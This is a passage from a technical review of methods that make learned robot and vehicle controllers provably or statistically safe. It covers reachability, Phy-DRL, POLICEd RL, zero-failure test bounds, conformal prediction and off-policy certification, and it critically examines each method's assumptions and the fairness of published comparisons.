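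Because the network can wrongly classify an unsafe state as safe, Tayal and colleagues lower the threshold for V̂ from zero to a slightly negative number, which they choose with a statistical test on simulated runs. Another limitation is that they trained the chasing vehicle's policy over a one-second horizon but applied it repeatedly for six seconds. It stayed safe in the runs they show, but safety over a short horizon does not imply safety over a longer one, as the example of the braking car with a half-second planning horizon showed.

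### When safety is a probability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, as described so far, assumes that the equations determine the motion exactly. If random disturbances of strength σ act on the system, the natural quantity is Ψ(τ, x), the highest achievable probability of staying in the safe set for another τ seconds. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, derive a differential equation for it, which in essence is

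∂Ψ/∂τ = max over u of [ f(x, u)·∇Ψ + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²Ψ) ].

The equation holds because the probability of staying safe from now on is the average of the probabilities a moment later, when slightly less time remains. The first term on the right accounts for the average motion, and the second for the random spread to neighbouring states. The two boundary conditions are Ψ = 1 inside the safe set when no time remains, and Ψ = 0 on the edge of the set.

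Safety over a whole run is hard to express as a sum of step-by-step rewards, which is what reinforcement learning maximizes. Hoshino and Nakahira solve this by adding a countdown clock to the state and ending the run at the first violation. The reward is 1 if the clock runs out and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward equals the probability of a safe run. This sparse reward gives the algorithm little to learn from, so they add the equation residual and the boundary errors to the training loss.

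These extra terms supply information about states that the training runs seldom or never visit. The equation relates the probability in each state to the probabilities in neighbouring states, all the way to the boundary, where the answer is known without any data. Wang and Nakahira (2023), in *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation*, prove that a network trained only on samples from part of the state space can fit them almost perfectly and still have arbitrarily large errors elsewhere. They also prove that the error is small everywhere if the average residual and boundary error are small over the whole domain and the functions involved are not too steep. In a one-dimensional example with a known answer, the average error was 0.003 with the equation and 0.092 for a curve-fitting method without it.

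In a 2024 experiment on a simulated system with two state variables, Hoshino and Nakahira estimated the probability of staying safe for 2 seconds from training runs of only 1 or 1.5 seconds. Shorter runs led to fewer violations during training, but the estimates stayed accurate only when the loss included the equation.

As in the pendulum example, however, a small residual at the sampled points does not ensure a correct answer. Hoshino and Nakahira's 2026 paper extends the method to reach-avoid problems, which ask for the probability of reaching a target before entering a forbidden region. In a one-dimensional test, they trained networks mainly on the residual, and six of the ten runs collapsed to a nearly trivial function. The residuals and boundary errors in those runs were no larger than in the successful ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning found the right policy in all ten runs but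 estimated the probabilities less accurately. A combined method, which starts with simulated runs and phases in the equation later, achieved both the right policy and accurate probabilities.

They then applied the combined method to a simulated drifting car with eight state variables, including time. Adding the equation made the estimates less accurate near the states visited in the ordinary training runs and more accurate further away, as one would expect if it mainly fills gaps in the data. Overall, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.066 to 0.059. That still means a typical error of about 0.24 in the probability, which is far too large to distinguish a 99% chance of success from a 90% one.

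The theory also requires noise in every direction of the state space. The braking car does not meet this requirement, because gusts and bumps affect its position only by changing its speed.

### Phy-DRL: a reward that implies safety

A run-time filter is unnecessary if the policy itself can be proved safe. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents such a design, Phy-DRL. It adds a learned correction from a neural network to the action Fs from a conventional linear controller, where s is the deviation of the state from its target. The linear controller comes from a simplified model, s(k+1) = As(k) + Ba(k), where a is now the action. The real machine may differ from this model in unknown ways.

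The safety measure is W(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix that the designer computes together with F. The states with W ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, the safety envelope, that lies within the limits. In the linear model without the learned correction, W shrinks at every step to at most a fraction α of its previous value. The safety part of the reward is

r = (next value of W that the linear model predicts) − (actual next value of W).

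If r ≥ α − 1 at every step, the system never leaves the envelope. The actual next value is the predicted value minus r, so it is at most αW + (1 − α), which cannot exceed 1 if W ≤ 1. With α = 0.9, for example, the learned action and the model error together can raise W by at most 0.1 above the predicted value.

The theorem turns safety into a condition on the reward, but it doesn't ensure that training will satisfy the condition. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that checking it would require tests throughout the envelope, and that if the linear model is too inaccurate, there may be no policy that satisfies it. The proof shows that the condition is tightest on the boundary of the envelope. Further inside, at W = 0.5 and α = 0.9, even r = −0.55 would be acceptable. TUM's *Physics-model-guided Control Policy Learning in CPS* describes a later version of the method that concentrates training on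 the boundary. A further version adds a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the learned one becomes unsafe.

Cao and colleagues first tested Phy-DRL on a simulated cart balancing a pole. They deliberately used a poor model without friction, and the linear controller alone did not keep the system safe. After 75,000 training steps, Phy-DRL kept the system inside the envelope from all the starting states they tested. A purely learned policy with a similar reward and the same amount of training was safe from a much smaller region of starting states.

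In the second experiment, a four-legged robot had to keep its height, heading and speed within limits on snowy and wet roads, with a slower and a faster test on each surface. Phy-DRL stayed within the limits in all four tests after a million training steps, while the purely learned policy violated them in all four after ten million. Phy-DRL also stayed inside the envelope in both slower tests, but the linear controller and a standard hand-designed one did so only in the slower test on the wet road. In the two faster tests, Phy-DRL stayed within the limits but not inside the envelope, so the theorem does not explain its safety there.

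### POLICEd RL: a simple policy near the limit

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) enforces a linear limit on the state, such as a maximum speed. The method requires a simulator it can query, but not the equations of motion. It defines a flat-sided buffer region just below the limit and restricts the neural network's output to an affine function (a constant plus a linear term) throughout that region. This restriction doesn't apply outside the buffer.

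This restriction makes the policy easy to check. Every state in the buffer is a weighted average of the buffer's corners, and the policy's action there is the same weighted average of its actions at the corners. If the machine's dynamics were affine too, a policy that pushed away from the limit at every corner would do so everywhere in the buffer. Real dynamics are not affine, but if they deviate from an affine function by at most ε, the push at any state is at most 2ε weaker than the weighted average of the pushes at the corners.

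Suppose the speed limit is 10 m/s, the buffer runs from 9 to 10 m/s, and the policy slows the car by 0.5 m/s² at both ends of the buffer. With ε = 0.2 m/s², the car slows by at least 0.1 m/s² throughout the buffer and cannot reach the limit from below. With ε = 0.3 m/s², the car could speed up somewhere inside the buffer, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε numerically from the simulator, so either an underestimate or a sim-to-real gap can invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the trained policy to push away at the corners. By solving a linear problem, they can check in advance whether such a policy exists. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated robot arm with seven joints.

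The original method covers only limits of relative degree 1, where the action directly affects the rate of change of the limited quantity. A speed limit qualifies, but a minimum distance from a wall does not, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the method to limits of higher relative degree by using the buffer to absorb the system's momentum, and demonstrates it on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. Both versions assume the system has no random disturbances.

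### Requirements for the model, actuators and sensors

These methods need different kinds of knowledge, and the strength of the actuators enters each guarantee in a different way.

| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Actuator authority and other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Equations that predict how h changes | In every state, some available action meets the condition |
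| Predictive filter | Equations and a bound on their error | The backup can reach the known safe set, and the search finishes in time |
| Hamilton–Jacobi value function | Exact equations | The stated action limits are correct, and any network error is small |
| Safety probability | Equations and the strength of the noise | The stated action limits are correct, and noise acts in every direction |
| Phy-DRL | A linear model close enough to the machine | The combined action meets the reward condition throughout the envelope |
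| POLICEd RL | A simulator and a bound on its nonlinearity | Available actions can push away from the limit at every corner of the buffer |

They all also need accurate measurements of the state. Suppose the braking car's speedometer shows 10 m/s when the true speed is 10.5 m/s. The car then needs 0.65 m more to stop than the filter calculates. A delay of 0.1 seconds between measurement and braking adds 1.05 m, and a distance sensor that reads 0.5 m too long brings the total to 2.2 m. The filter with k = 5 first brakes when it calculates h = 2 m, and by then the car can no longer stop in time, even on the dry road with a perfect model. Subtracting 2.2 m from h would restore the guarantee, provided the errors never exceed these values.

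## Statistical tests that certify a trained policy

Unlike run-time filters and safety functions, a statistical test does not need a model of how the machine moves. An engineer runs the finished policy many times, counts the failures and calculates how high the true failure rate could still be. The policy can be a black box, because the test uses only its behaviour. Choosing where to run the test is difficult, because simulated runs show only how the policy behaves in the simulator, while real runs expose the machine to a policy that may be unsafe.

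### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent. It then completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε, the engineer chooses n so that a policy with a failure rate of ε would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

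For ε = 0.001, the right side is 2,994.2, so claiming a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence requires 2,995 runs without a failure. At this confidence level, the required number of runs is about 3/ε when ε is small.

| Claimed failure rate | Confidence | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 90% | 45 |
| Under 1% | 95% | 299 |
| Under 1% | 99% | 459 |
| Under 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
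| Under 0.1% | 99% | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, but certifying a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes combining tests with proof. If a proof covers all but one case in a thousand, three million test runs on the remaining cases are enough.

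A policy passes reliably only if its true failure rate is well below the claimed limit. Even with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. An engineer can plan for this by allowing one failure in 4,742 runs, which supports the same claim, but must choose this plan before the test starts.

For any number of failures k in n runs, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the policy's failure rate with confidence 1 − δ. The bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for buyers who receive a policy as a remote service and cannot inspect it. It counts a run as a failure if the run exceeds the safety budget or misses the task, because a policy that ended every run at once would otherwise have a perfect safety record. It repeats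 the test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise to map the conditions in which the policy is acceptable. The confidence level applies to each bound separately, so at 90% confidence up to a tenth of the bounds on the map could be wrong on average.

All these figures assume independent runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 robot trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 13.9%, and 50 show only that it is below 5.8%. It adds that trials may also be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. For example, a team that runs all 2,995 braking tests on one dry afternoon has sampled the road's friction only once.

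### Conformal prediction: correcting a learned safety function

Tayal and colleagues correct errors in their neural safety function with conformal prediction, which uses the errors on a set of test cases to set a limit for new cases. Each test case gets a score, higher for worse outcomes. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the n test cases, it is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1, so it has the worst score with probability 1/(n + 1). This holds for any network, regardless of how well it was trained.

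In their method, the score is the outcome of a simulated run, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw states at random from those the network labels safe.
2. Simulate the policy from each state, and count the runs that break a constraint or exceed their cost allowance.
3. If the count is too high for the target, lower the network's safety threshold, which removes the most doubtful states, and count again.

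The tests used 300,000 samples and allowed a 10⁻¹⁰ probability that the resulting claim is false. For a target of 99.9% safe states, this permits about 195 unsafe samples (0.065%), while an unsafe rate of exactly 0.1% would produce 300 on average. The boat among boulders met the 99.9% target without correction. The five agents crossing paths needed a threshold of −0.09 for the same target, and the vehicle chasing a moving target needed −0.04 for a target of 99%.

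The theorem's inequality, as printed, leaves out one term of the binomial sum. If no samples were unsafe, the printed version would certify any failure rate after a single run. Restoring the term gives the zero-failure formula above and hardly changes results based on 300,000 samples.

A similar test measures how well the network predicts cost. For 99% of the states it labels safe, the predicted and actual costs differed by at most 13.6% of the maximum possible cost for the boat, 13.7% for the vehicle and 6.8% for the agents.

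The 99.9% figure is the share of states that are safe. The unsafe 0.1% may be clustered beside an obstacle, and a robot that always starts there would fail every time.

### Statistical model checking: returning failures to training

Statistical model checking applies the same counting to whole runs. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use it during training and turn every failure into a training example. They build on *SMC-ES* (2026), which introduced this loop of training and testing. The policy learns by an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered copies of the network, scores each on complete simulated runs, and moves the weights towards the better copies. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which reuses the protocol, favours an evolution strategy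 over reinforcement learning at high control rates, where successive states are almost identical.

The procedure by Curcio and colleagues alternates between training and testing:

1. Calculate a region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe, using a linear model of the machine. The region is an ellipsoid, like the safety envelope in Phy-DRL.
2. Train the network on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state from the region and a sequence of disturbances.
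3. Draw new scenarios at random and simulate them. If any run breaks a constraint or earns much less reward than the worst training run, add it to the training set, retrain and restart the test.
4. After a clean test, lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid and repeat. If training then finds no policy that passes, restore the last successful length and try another axis.

By the zero-failure formula, 459 runs without a failure support the claim, with 99% confidence, that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a simulated quadrotor.

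As ratios of volume, both figures correspond to axes about 57% longer on average. The quadrotor's figure is much larger because volume grows quickly with the number of state variables, and the quadrotor has twelve while the cart-pole has four. The initial and enlarged regions also carry different guarantees. In the initial region, the linear controller is safe from every state as long as the linear model is correct. The guarantee for the enlarged region allows up to 1% of scenarios to fail, but it is tested on the full nonlinear simulator.

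Several reinforcement-learning policies failed the same test, although they had trained with domain randomisation. The table shows how often they broke a constraint.

| Policy | Cart-pole, initial region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
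| With a stability-based reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| With an expected-cost constraint | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| Learned correction to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

The comparison gives the new method two advantages. Its policies trained on their own failures until they passed, while the other policies got no further training after failing. It also used up to 1,000 processor cores for 2.5 hours on the cart-pole and 14 hours on the quadrotor, while the other methods used a single core for about 4 and 10 hours.

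Repeated testing also weakens the stated confidence. A 1% chance of passing an unsafe policy applies to a single test, but the loop keeps testing new policies until one passes. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 1% chance of passing in independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%.

Curcio and colleagues then ran their policies and the linear controller on a physical cart-pole and a physical quadrotor. With the cart starting 0.28 m off centre, a policy trained with sensor and actuator noise settled in 85 control steps, or 1.7 seconds, while the linear controller took 967 steps. On the quadrotor, the policy trained with noise followed the route most accurately, both in still air and in front of a powerful fan. The linear controller failed in front of the fan.

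The researchers also tried policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the statistical test on the initial region. The one trained without noise could not stabilise the cart-pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its route in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for use. The failures show that a policy can pass the test in one simulator and fail in another. The physical trials were too few to check the 1% claim. Six successful cart-pole runs, one for each starting position with and without the fan, would show only that the failure rate is below 39%, with 95% confidence.

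### Latent barrier certificates

Some policies act on camera images, which don't come with a convenient list of state variables. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) describes a method for these policies that uses no equations of motion. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called its latent state, with a network called a variational autoencoder. It then fits two linear boundaries between safe and unsafe latent states, one strict and one lenient, to 1,000 simulated runs.

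Fitting a boundary to the test runs makes the result look better than it is, and the bound has to allow for this. With k violations in N runs and q fitted parameters, they use

ε = [k + q − 1 + √(2(k + q − 1) ln(1/δ))] / N.

Each parameter after the first therefore raises the bound as much as an observed violation does. With no violations and δ = 0.001, the bound is 2.2% for a boundary with 11 parameters and 0.7% for a rule fixed before the test.

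The gap between the boundaries contains states whose safety is doubtful. Prashant and Easwaran generate such states with the autoencoder and continue training from starting points that lead to them. On a simulated cart-pole, this narrowed the estimated range of violation probability from 21–48% to 10–15%. On a simulated four-legged robot, the range shrank from 11–41% to 9–18%, while the same amount of ordinary extra training produced a range of 20–45%. Refinement makes the certificates more precise, but the violation probabilities are still far too high for a safety-critical machine.

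The method also assumes that runs in training represent runs in operation. The paper calls this assumption trivial, but the sim-to-real gap violates it. The latent state can also be wrong if an image is blurred or the encoder is inaccurate. *From Points to Sets* (2026) checks a whole set of possible latent states, because a certificate checked at a single latent point does not in general guarantee that the true state is safe.

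### Testing a policy before it runs

If the simulator contains only dry roads, no number of simulated tests will reveal that the braking car crashes on a wet one, and discovering this through tests on real roads would mean crashing the car.

Tangri and Calliess avoid this choice with a method called Dejavu. They assume that an older policy already controls the real machine safely, and use its recorded runs to estimate how a new candidate, trained in simulation, would perform on that machine. The candidate does not control the machine until it has passed this test.

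The estimate relies on importance weights, and both policies must choose their actions with some randomness. Suppose the old policy brakes early in 90% of runs and late in 10%, while the candidate would brake early in half and late in half. In 1,000 recorded runs of the old policy, the 900 early-braking runs have no violations and the 100 late-braking runs have two. To represent the candidate, each early-braking run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each late-braking run a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The candidate's estimated violation rate is 2 × 5/1,000 = 1%, five times the old policy's 0.2%.

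The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the machine's transition probabilities. Both policies run on the same machine, so the transition probabilities cancel when the candidate's probability is divided by the old policy's, and the calculation doesn't include a friction coefficient.

For a run with many decisions, the weight at step t is the product of all the ratios so far,

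ρₜ = [π̃(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π̃(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where π is the old policy, π̃ the candidate, and π(a|s) the probability of action a in state s. The average of ρ₀c₀ + γρ₁c₁ + γ²ρ₂c₂ + … over the old policy's runs then equals the candidate's expected total cost on the real system.

Statistical tests for certifying a policy are older than sim-to-real transfer. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a confidence bound to estimates of a policy's performance made from data collected under other policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used the bound to decide whether to adopt a new policy, a method known as HCPI. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ.

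The weights make this difficult because a few runs can receive enormous weights and dominate the average, so an exact bound has to be very conservative. According to *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), HCPI can use less conservative bounds, such as one based on Student's t-test, but its inventors call the resulting policies only "semi-safe" because the test's assumptions may be false.

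### Betting that the candidate is safe

Dejavu limits the influence of large weights by capping ρₜ at e, about 2.72. With costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and runs of 1,000 steps, the weighted cost of a run then lies between 0 and 272. Dividing this cost by 272 gives a number Y between 0 and 1.

An ordinary confidence bound holds for a fixed number of runs. Checking it after every few runs and stopping when it looks favourable gives chance more opportunities to produce a false result. Dejavu uses a betting confidence sequence, which remains valid however often one checks it:

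1. Suppose that the candidate's average Y is m, the value that corresponds to the cost limit. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Before looking at the next recorded run, choose a stake λ from the earlier results.
3. Multiply the capital by 1 + λ(m − Y). It grows if the weighted cost is below the limit and shrinks if it is above.
4. Accept the candidate if the capital ever reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of error.

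If the true average is m or higher, the bets do not make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A large capital is therefore strong evidence that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Dejavu also subtracts an allowance for costs after the last recorded step.

Even a perfect candidate needs hundreds of real runs. In the experiment with a running robot, the cost limit is 5 and the first test has α = 0.01875, so the capital must grow 53-fold. If every recorded cost is zero, each run increases the capital by at most 0.94%, because Dejavu also limits the size of each bet. The test therefore needs at least 427 real runs. Raising the cap on the weights would increase the number of runs roughly in proportion.

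A model of the costs could make the estimate less noisy. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combined such a model with importance weights and found much larger improvements on a simulated task than with weights alone, where the method could not accept a policy that differed much from the old one. Tangri and Calliess decided against combining the two because it triples the range of possible values, which makes the betting test slower even when the model is good.

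### An error budget for unlimited updates

A company that improves its controller every month runs many tests, and each may accept an unsafe policy by chance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the total error probability over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”*. With δ = 0.075, the bound exceeds 100% after 14 rounds.

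Dejavu divides a fixed budget among all future tests. In the simplest version, test k, counting from zero, gets a share of 1/((k+1)(k+2)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They add up to 1 over infinitely many tests. With a budget of 0.075, the first test could use 0.0375, the second 0.0125 and the third 0.00625.

The shares shrink quickly, and a test with a smaller share needs more data. Tangri and Calliess slow the decline by passing a test's share on to the next test whenever it accepts a policy. If the accepted policy is safe, the test made no error and its share is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the first failure has already happened, and later errors don't matter to the budget because it limits only the chance of a first failure. As long as every test succeeds, the share available to each one approaches 0.048 instead of zero.

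If a candidate is rejected, the old policy stays in control and its recorded runs can also help test the next candidate. Once a candidate is accepted, it takes over and collection starts again. The theorem requires that training never use these runs, since a candidate fitted to them would look safer than it is. Dejavu therefore trains candidates only in the simulator.

### What simulator quality changes

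The simulator produces the candidate policies but is not used to test them. If it is poor, most candidates will exceed the cost limit on the real system, and the test should reject them. A good simulator produces candidates whose costs are further below the limit, so they pass sooner.

Tangri and Calliess call the difference between the limit and the candidate's weighted cost the slack, s. If the data are noisy, the number of runs needed grows roughly with σ²/s², where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted cost, so halving the slack quadruples the number of runs. The guaranteed slack is the margin left in training minus the sim-to-real gap, so a more accurate simulator reduces the number of real runs needed without changing the permitted error.

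During simulated training, a penalty also keeps each candidate close to the old policy. This keeps the weights near 1 but limits improvement to small steps.

### Experiments with Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with one simulator for training and another that stood in for the real system:

- HalfCheetahVelocity, in which a two-legged robot must run fast but pays a cost for every step above 3.21 m/s.
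- PointGoal, in which a robot must reach targets while avoiding 16 hazard zones.
- IcyLake, in which an agent must cross a small frozen grid while avoiding icy tiles.

The experiments used training simulators that were deliberately too optimistic. The stand-in robots had motors 10% to 30% stronger and less damping, and in PointGoal each action also took effect one step late. On the real lake, moves succeeded 30% to 40% of the time, instead of 50% as in the simulator. Each method ran 20 times with different random seeds. The total error budget was 0.10, with 0.075 for the updates and 0.025 for the starting policy.

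Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement among simulators, was also safe. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which learns directly on the stand-in system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

These comparisons are uneven because the methods differed in data and tuning. HCPI trained on a fifth of the real data and had no simulator, so its poor result reflects its training as well as its test. SPiDR used no real data in the main count, but the researchers tuned its penalty with trials on the stand-in system for each task. Dejavu needed no such tuning but used an average of 9.6 million real steps on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8.7 million on PointGoal and 0.8 million on IcyLake. At 50 steps a second, 9.6 million steps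 would take a real robot 53 hours.

Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the error budget. Even if no unsafe policy were accepted with any of them, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability would be 13.9%, above the permitted 10%.

"Safe" here means that the expected cost is acceptable, as in a CMDP. With γ = 0.99, a cost limit of 5 on HalfCheetahVelocity allows the robot to exceed the speed limit in 5% of its steps. This kind of certificate would be enough for a collision constraint only if the designer set a very low cost limit, which would leave little slack and require much more data.

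### When the weight cap binds

Dejavu's proof assumes that the weight ρₜ never exceeds the cap in any possible run, which severely limits how much the candidate can differ from the old policy. A ratio of 1.01 at every step multiplies to 2.70 after 100 steps, so the candidate can make each recorded action only about 1% more likely than the old policy did, or 0.1% for runs of 1,000 steps. Three steps with a ratio of 1.5 are enough to exceed the cap. In most runs, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, which allows larger differences in practice, but the proof also requires the weight to stay within the cap in runs where they don't.

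The experiments violated this condition. Tangri and Calliess report the retained mass, which is the average weight left after capping and would be exactly 1 if the cap never took effect. It averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks. Capping can only reduce the estimated cost, so the error makes a candidate policy look safer than it is.

They prove that the error is at most the maximum cost per step times the discounted sum of the missing weight. The last column below applies the reported average to every step.

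| Task | Cost limit | Mean retained mass | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| PointGoal | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

The true errors are probably much smaller, because the early steps count most and lose the least weight, and few steps incur the maximum cost. If costs were unrelated to the weights, a retained mass of 0.80 would turn a true cost of 5 into an estimate of 4. The measured costs of the accepted policies also support the method. But the theorem no longer guarantees the result, and no policy could pass the test on HalfCheetahVelocity if the largest possible error were added to the estimate.

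The allowance for costs after the last recorded step is negligible for runs of 1,000 steps, but for IcyLake's 100-step runs the published formula gives 36.6, far above the limit of 1.4. The test can work on these runs only if costs stop when the run ends.

The method also assumes that the starting policy is safe on the real system. If nobody knows whether it is, the only way to find out is to run it. The starting policy must also sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. A car that always brakes 12 m from the wall provides no data on braking at 8 m, and adding late braking at random would create the risk that the method is meant to avoid.

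Finally, the runs must be independent, start from states drawn from the same distribution, and have unchanging dynamics. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many machines operate continuously without resets and change over time.

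## Simulated comparisons with purely data-driven learning

A certificate describes how safe one policy is, but not whether built-in physics made it safer than a policy learned purely from data with the same resources. Testing that requires an experiment that varies only the amount of physics, and most published comparisons change several things at once.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

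The physics-informed and purely data-driven learners should have the same simulator, amount of data and computing time, and researchers should tune both with equal care. A learner trained in a simulator already benefits from physics, even if its network and loss contain no physics equations. The amount of data can be hard to count because some physics-informed methods run the simulator many extra times to calculate a single reward.

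*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) compared their method with a weak baseline. The review also found widespread signs that researchers leave negative results unpublished or report only favourable measurements.

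The 79% figure does not apply to safe control, because the fluid studies tested new machine-learning methods against weak baselines from conventional physics. In safe control, the new method usually includes the physics, and the baseline is purely data-driven learning. But researchers have the same incentive to choose weak baselines, and in every comparison below, the developers of one method also set up the methods it was compared with.

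### Training on the equation against training on penalties

Tayal and colleagues compared their policy, derived from a network trained on a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, with two methods that treat safety as a penalty. The first, C-SAC, is based on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and learns from simulated steps without access to the system's equations. The second, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), needs no training. At every step, it uses the equations to simulate 8,000 action sequences over a short horizon and favours those that score best.

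| Method | Boat among boulders | Vehicle chasing a target | Five agents crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayal and colleagues | 100% safe | 100% safe | 100% safe |
| MPPI | 89% safe, cost 33% higher | 72% safe, cost 18% higher | 90% safe, cost 148% higher |
| C-SAC | 76% safe, cost 7.5% higher | 66% safe, cost 101% higher | Collisions, cost 164% higher |

MPPI used the same equations as the best-performing method and was still unsafe in 10% to 28% of runs, so access to physics cannot explain the whole difference. How each method handles the safety constraint also matters. MPPI only penalizes entering an obstacle, so it can choose an unsafe path that performs well enough otherwise, while the Hamilton–Jacobi formulation rules out unsafe paths however well they perform.

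C-SAC was a weak baseline. The paper calls it a Lagrangian method, which would normally raise the weight on safety until the policy met its constraint. But according to the appendix, the reward included a fixed penalty of 100 for each unsafe step and a bonus of 100 for each step close to the target. Assuming collisions don't end a run, and ignoring discounting, spending five steps inside a boulder increases the total reward if it brings the boat to the island six steps sooner.

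The training effort differed too. C-SAC trained on 2.5 million simulated steps for the vehicle, which has 8 state variables, but only 1 million for the five agents, which have 20. If every training epoch used all 65,000 sample points, the physics-informed network evaluated the boat's equations about 13 billion times. These evaluations aren't equivalent to simulated steps, so the counts don't show which method was more efficient. But Tayal and colleagues report that C-SAC's training time rose more steeply with the number of state variables.

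### A penalty from the equations of motion

Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026) matched physics-informed and purely data-driven learning more closely in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*. Their method, PIPER, keeps the same simulator and learning algorithm and adds a physics term to the policy's loss. They tuned the ordinary algorithms with an equivalent search, trained each version five times and tested it on 100 episodes per checkpoint.

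The term comes from the equation of motion of a robot arm,

M(q)q̈ + b = τ,

where q lists the joint angles, M describes the arm's inertia, b collects gravity and other forces, and τ is the motor torque. A second network, the proxy, predicts the acceleration that a torque a would cause. The penalty is the squared length of

r = M × (predicted acceleration) + b − a.

The table compares each ordinary algorithm with its physics-informed version on four simulated tasks.

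| Task | Success rate | Steps to 95% success | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching (SAC) | 100% → 100% | 24,250 → 13,250 | 7.55 → 2.15 mm |
| Pushing | 98% → 100% | 420,000 → 310,000 | 12.4 → 8.1 mm |
| Sliding | 85% → 92% | 850,000 → 680,000 | 50.2 → 20.1 mm |
| Picking and placing | 96% → 99% | 470,000 → 362,000 | 8.5 → 4.2 mm |

The physics-informed versions needed 20% to 45% fewer steps, but their extra calculations added 15% to 20% to wall-clock training time. If that overhead applies to each step, the time saved on the sliding task shrinks to between 4% and 8%. The sliding figures are also puzzling, because the step count is for reaching 95% success and neither version's reported success rate is that high. Perhaps both reached 95% briefly during training.

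It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from physics. The simulator obeys the equation of motion for every torque, so a equals M times the true acceleration plus b. Substituting this into the formula for r leaves

r = M × (predicted acceleration − true acceleration),

at least when the arm touches nothing. This is the proxy's prediction error, weighted by inertia. Chandra and colleagues say that their formula avoids this collapse, but the algebra suggests that the penalty steers the policy towards torques whose effects the proxy predicts well. That may stabilise training, but a penalty on prediction error without M might do the same, and the paper doesn't test one. The published losses for reaching, pushing and sliding also include the squared distance between the gripper and its target, which is information about the task, not physics.

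The study measured no safety violations, and physical consistency alone does not prevent collisions.

### Rewarding room to manoeuvre

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, put the physics in the reward and tested whether it prevents collisions. At each training step, their method simulates 150 possible futures, each one second long, and discards those that hit an obstacle. It then estimates the volume V of the region that the remaining futures can reach. The reward is

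exp(−distance to target) × log(cV),

where c is a constant. For a car speeding towards a nearby wall, almost every simulated future ends in a crash, so V is tiny and the reward is very low. The reward is positive only where V exceeds 1/c, so a smaller c makes the policy more cautious.

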